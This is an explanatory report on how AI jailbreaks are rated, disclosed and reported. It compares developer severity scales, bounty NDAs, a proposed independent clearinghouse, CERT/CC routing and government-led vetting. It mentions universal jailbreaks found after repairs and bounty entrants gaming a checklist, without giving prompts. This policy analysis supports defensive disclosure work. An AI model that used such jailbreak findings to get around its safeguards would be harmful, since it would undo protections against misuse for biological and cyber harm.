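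Under Anthropic's draft, a lenient developer gains most by scoring capability gain as zero, because a zero there ends the scoring. The developer also chooses the tool for comparison, and can almost always find one that does something similar. A reader who sees only "CJS-0" can't tell whether that tool was nearly as good or merely related. If the developer published the four scores and the comparison results, an outsider could at least see which judgement decided the rating.

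Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeals process. Developers would publish their criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and a researcher who disagreed with a grade could ask an independent expert to review it. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count such cases in its published statistics. This would leave developers in charge of their products while letting others see whether they habitually under-grade.

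Resilient Cyber wants an established standards group to own the severity scale instead of the developers, whom it compares to software vendors that score flaws in their own products. It prefers the AI Vulnerability Scoring System project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The blog's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, US government agencies and MIT, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without removing it. The move might also prevent what the author considers the worst outcome, in which every company and regulator has its own scale and nobody can compare the results.

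### Reporting a jailbreak privately

Outside judges can only rate jailbreaks they hear about, and few companies have a channel for reporting one. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction, but both require a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

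Under the older custom in software security, the person who found a flaw kept it from the public for a few months but could still tell other companies with the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty agreements don't clearly allow this, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models may be free to warn only one of them. The agreements also keep the finding from governments indefinitely. Confidentiality could also lower the jailbreak's rating, since Anthropic's draft scores a technique 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

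Researchers who report a jailbreak haven't seen the criteria that graders will use to rate it. A finding that one company puts in its top category might hardly interest another. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that companies dispute its severity judgements, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

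Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, because criminals can use a jailbreak that a researcher publishes before the company has fixed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* similarly describes some material meant for sharing among companies as too sensitive to publish. In biology, the danger can continue after the fix, because a patch doesn't make a correct answer about a pathogen any less useful.

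Companies also have a reason to keep some grading details private. Some entrants in Anthropic's first bounty passed its checklist with very long answers, and a fully public checklist would make this easier. But a company can publish what counts as a serious jailbreak without publishing the full checklist.

None of this justifies permanent secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep harmful outputs and complete prompts secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable time has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. The proposal seems to meet the main safety concern, since a general description helps an attacker much less than a complete prompt. A company might still reasonably object if its fix blocked only one version of a technique, because even a general description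 could then help someone find another version.

Anthropic already accepts some of these terms for cybersecurity in its open channel for Fable 5 jailbreaks, which runs on the reporting platform HackerOne and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened the channel because of government pressure after the June suspension, not because cybersecurity jailbreaks are more serious than biological ones. There was certainly pressure, but security researchers also have decades of experience with publishing software flaws safely, and nothing comparable exists for biological weapons. The channel pays nothing, although Anthropic has written that without well-paid legitimate routes, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

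According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers users to report problems inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a "thumbs-down" button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form with no commitment to act. Neither had a place to explain how the jailbreak worked, which an engineer would most need to know.

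They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence from other companies supports both sides. Anthropic says it blocked the Amazon technique almost completely in less than three weeks, but AISI found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after every round of repairs. Even if lasting repairs take long-term work, Google would benefit from knowing which attacks succeed. Google helped draft Anthropic's severity scale and co-founded the Forum, so it is helping to decide how people should rate jailbreaks, but it gives outsiders no formal way to report one in its own models.

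Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also keeps companies quiet. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. However, an unanswered warning could also look bad in court. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. This shows that liability matters to developers, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

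### Judges outside the companies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would check who was submitting each jailbreak, have specialists examine the output, and grade every submission by the same criteria. It would then warn all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and help the researcher publish afterwards. Participating companies would pay for the bounties. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were, and how long each repair took.

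Those statistics might be the most valuable part, because repair times are now almost entirely private. Companies would also stop grading themselves. Gleave has a stake in the proposal, since his organisation would be an obvious candidate to provide some of the specialists, but the proposal doesn't depend on who gets the work.

The clearinghouse would have its own problems. It would hold working jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Its income would come from the companies whose products it graded. It could also do little about downloaded copies of open-weight models. Developers can't repair those copies, so keeping a jailbreak secret for a few months would only delay the danger.

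The model for the idea is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988. In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so researchers can report them without waiting for a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool early-stage and say it depends on developers choosing to respond. If a company refuses to deal with jailbreaks, reporting one through CERT/CC may achieve no more than sending an email.

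Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a private alternative, an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other leading AI developers. This could warn several companies quickly, but it doesn't give the researcher or the public an independent judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

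Testing firms provide another kind of independent judgement. Gray Swan publishes results for 54 models on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and says it tests each new release and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The results show how a model compares with others under Gray Swan's attacks, but not the severity of a jailbreak that someone else has just posted on X.

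CNAS would give the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce and rate attacks, run a single, permanent place to report jailbreaks, and share the results across the government. They would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. If a jailbreak threatened particular systems, the government could help the owners strengthen them on a scale that no AI company or clearinghouse could match.

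Unlike a clearinghouse, the government can also compel a company to act and compare a jailbreak with classified information about what hostile states can already do. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, and the National Security Agency spies on foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it might want to keep a powerful technique for itself. CNAS would also have the agencies authorise public disclosure, so researchers who now need a company's permission to publish might have to wait for an official's.

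Government judges may be no more open about their criteria than companies are. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of leading models with OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't plan to publish the details. The White House is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The columnist thinks the secrecy hides very little, because the government doesn't yet have a mature method, and that officials have a legitimate reason to keep knowledge of offensive capabilities private. That may justify withholding test results, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the criteria, which Anthropic and the Forum have published for their own schemes.
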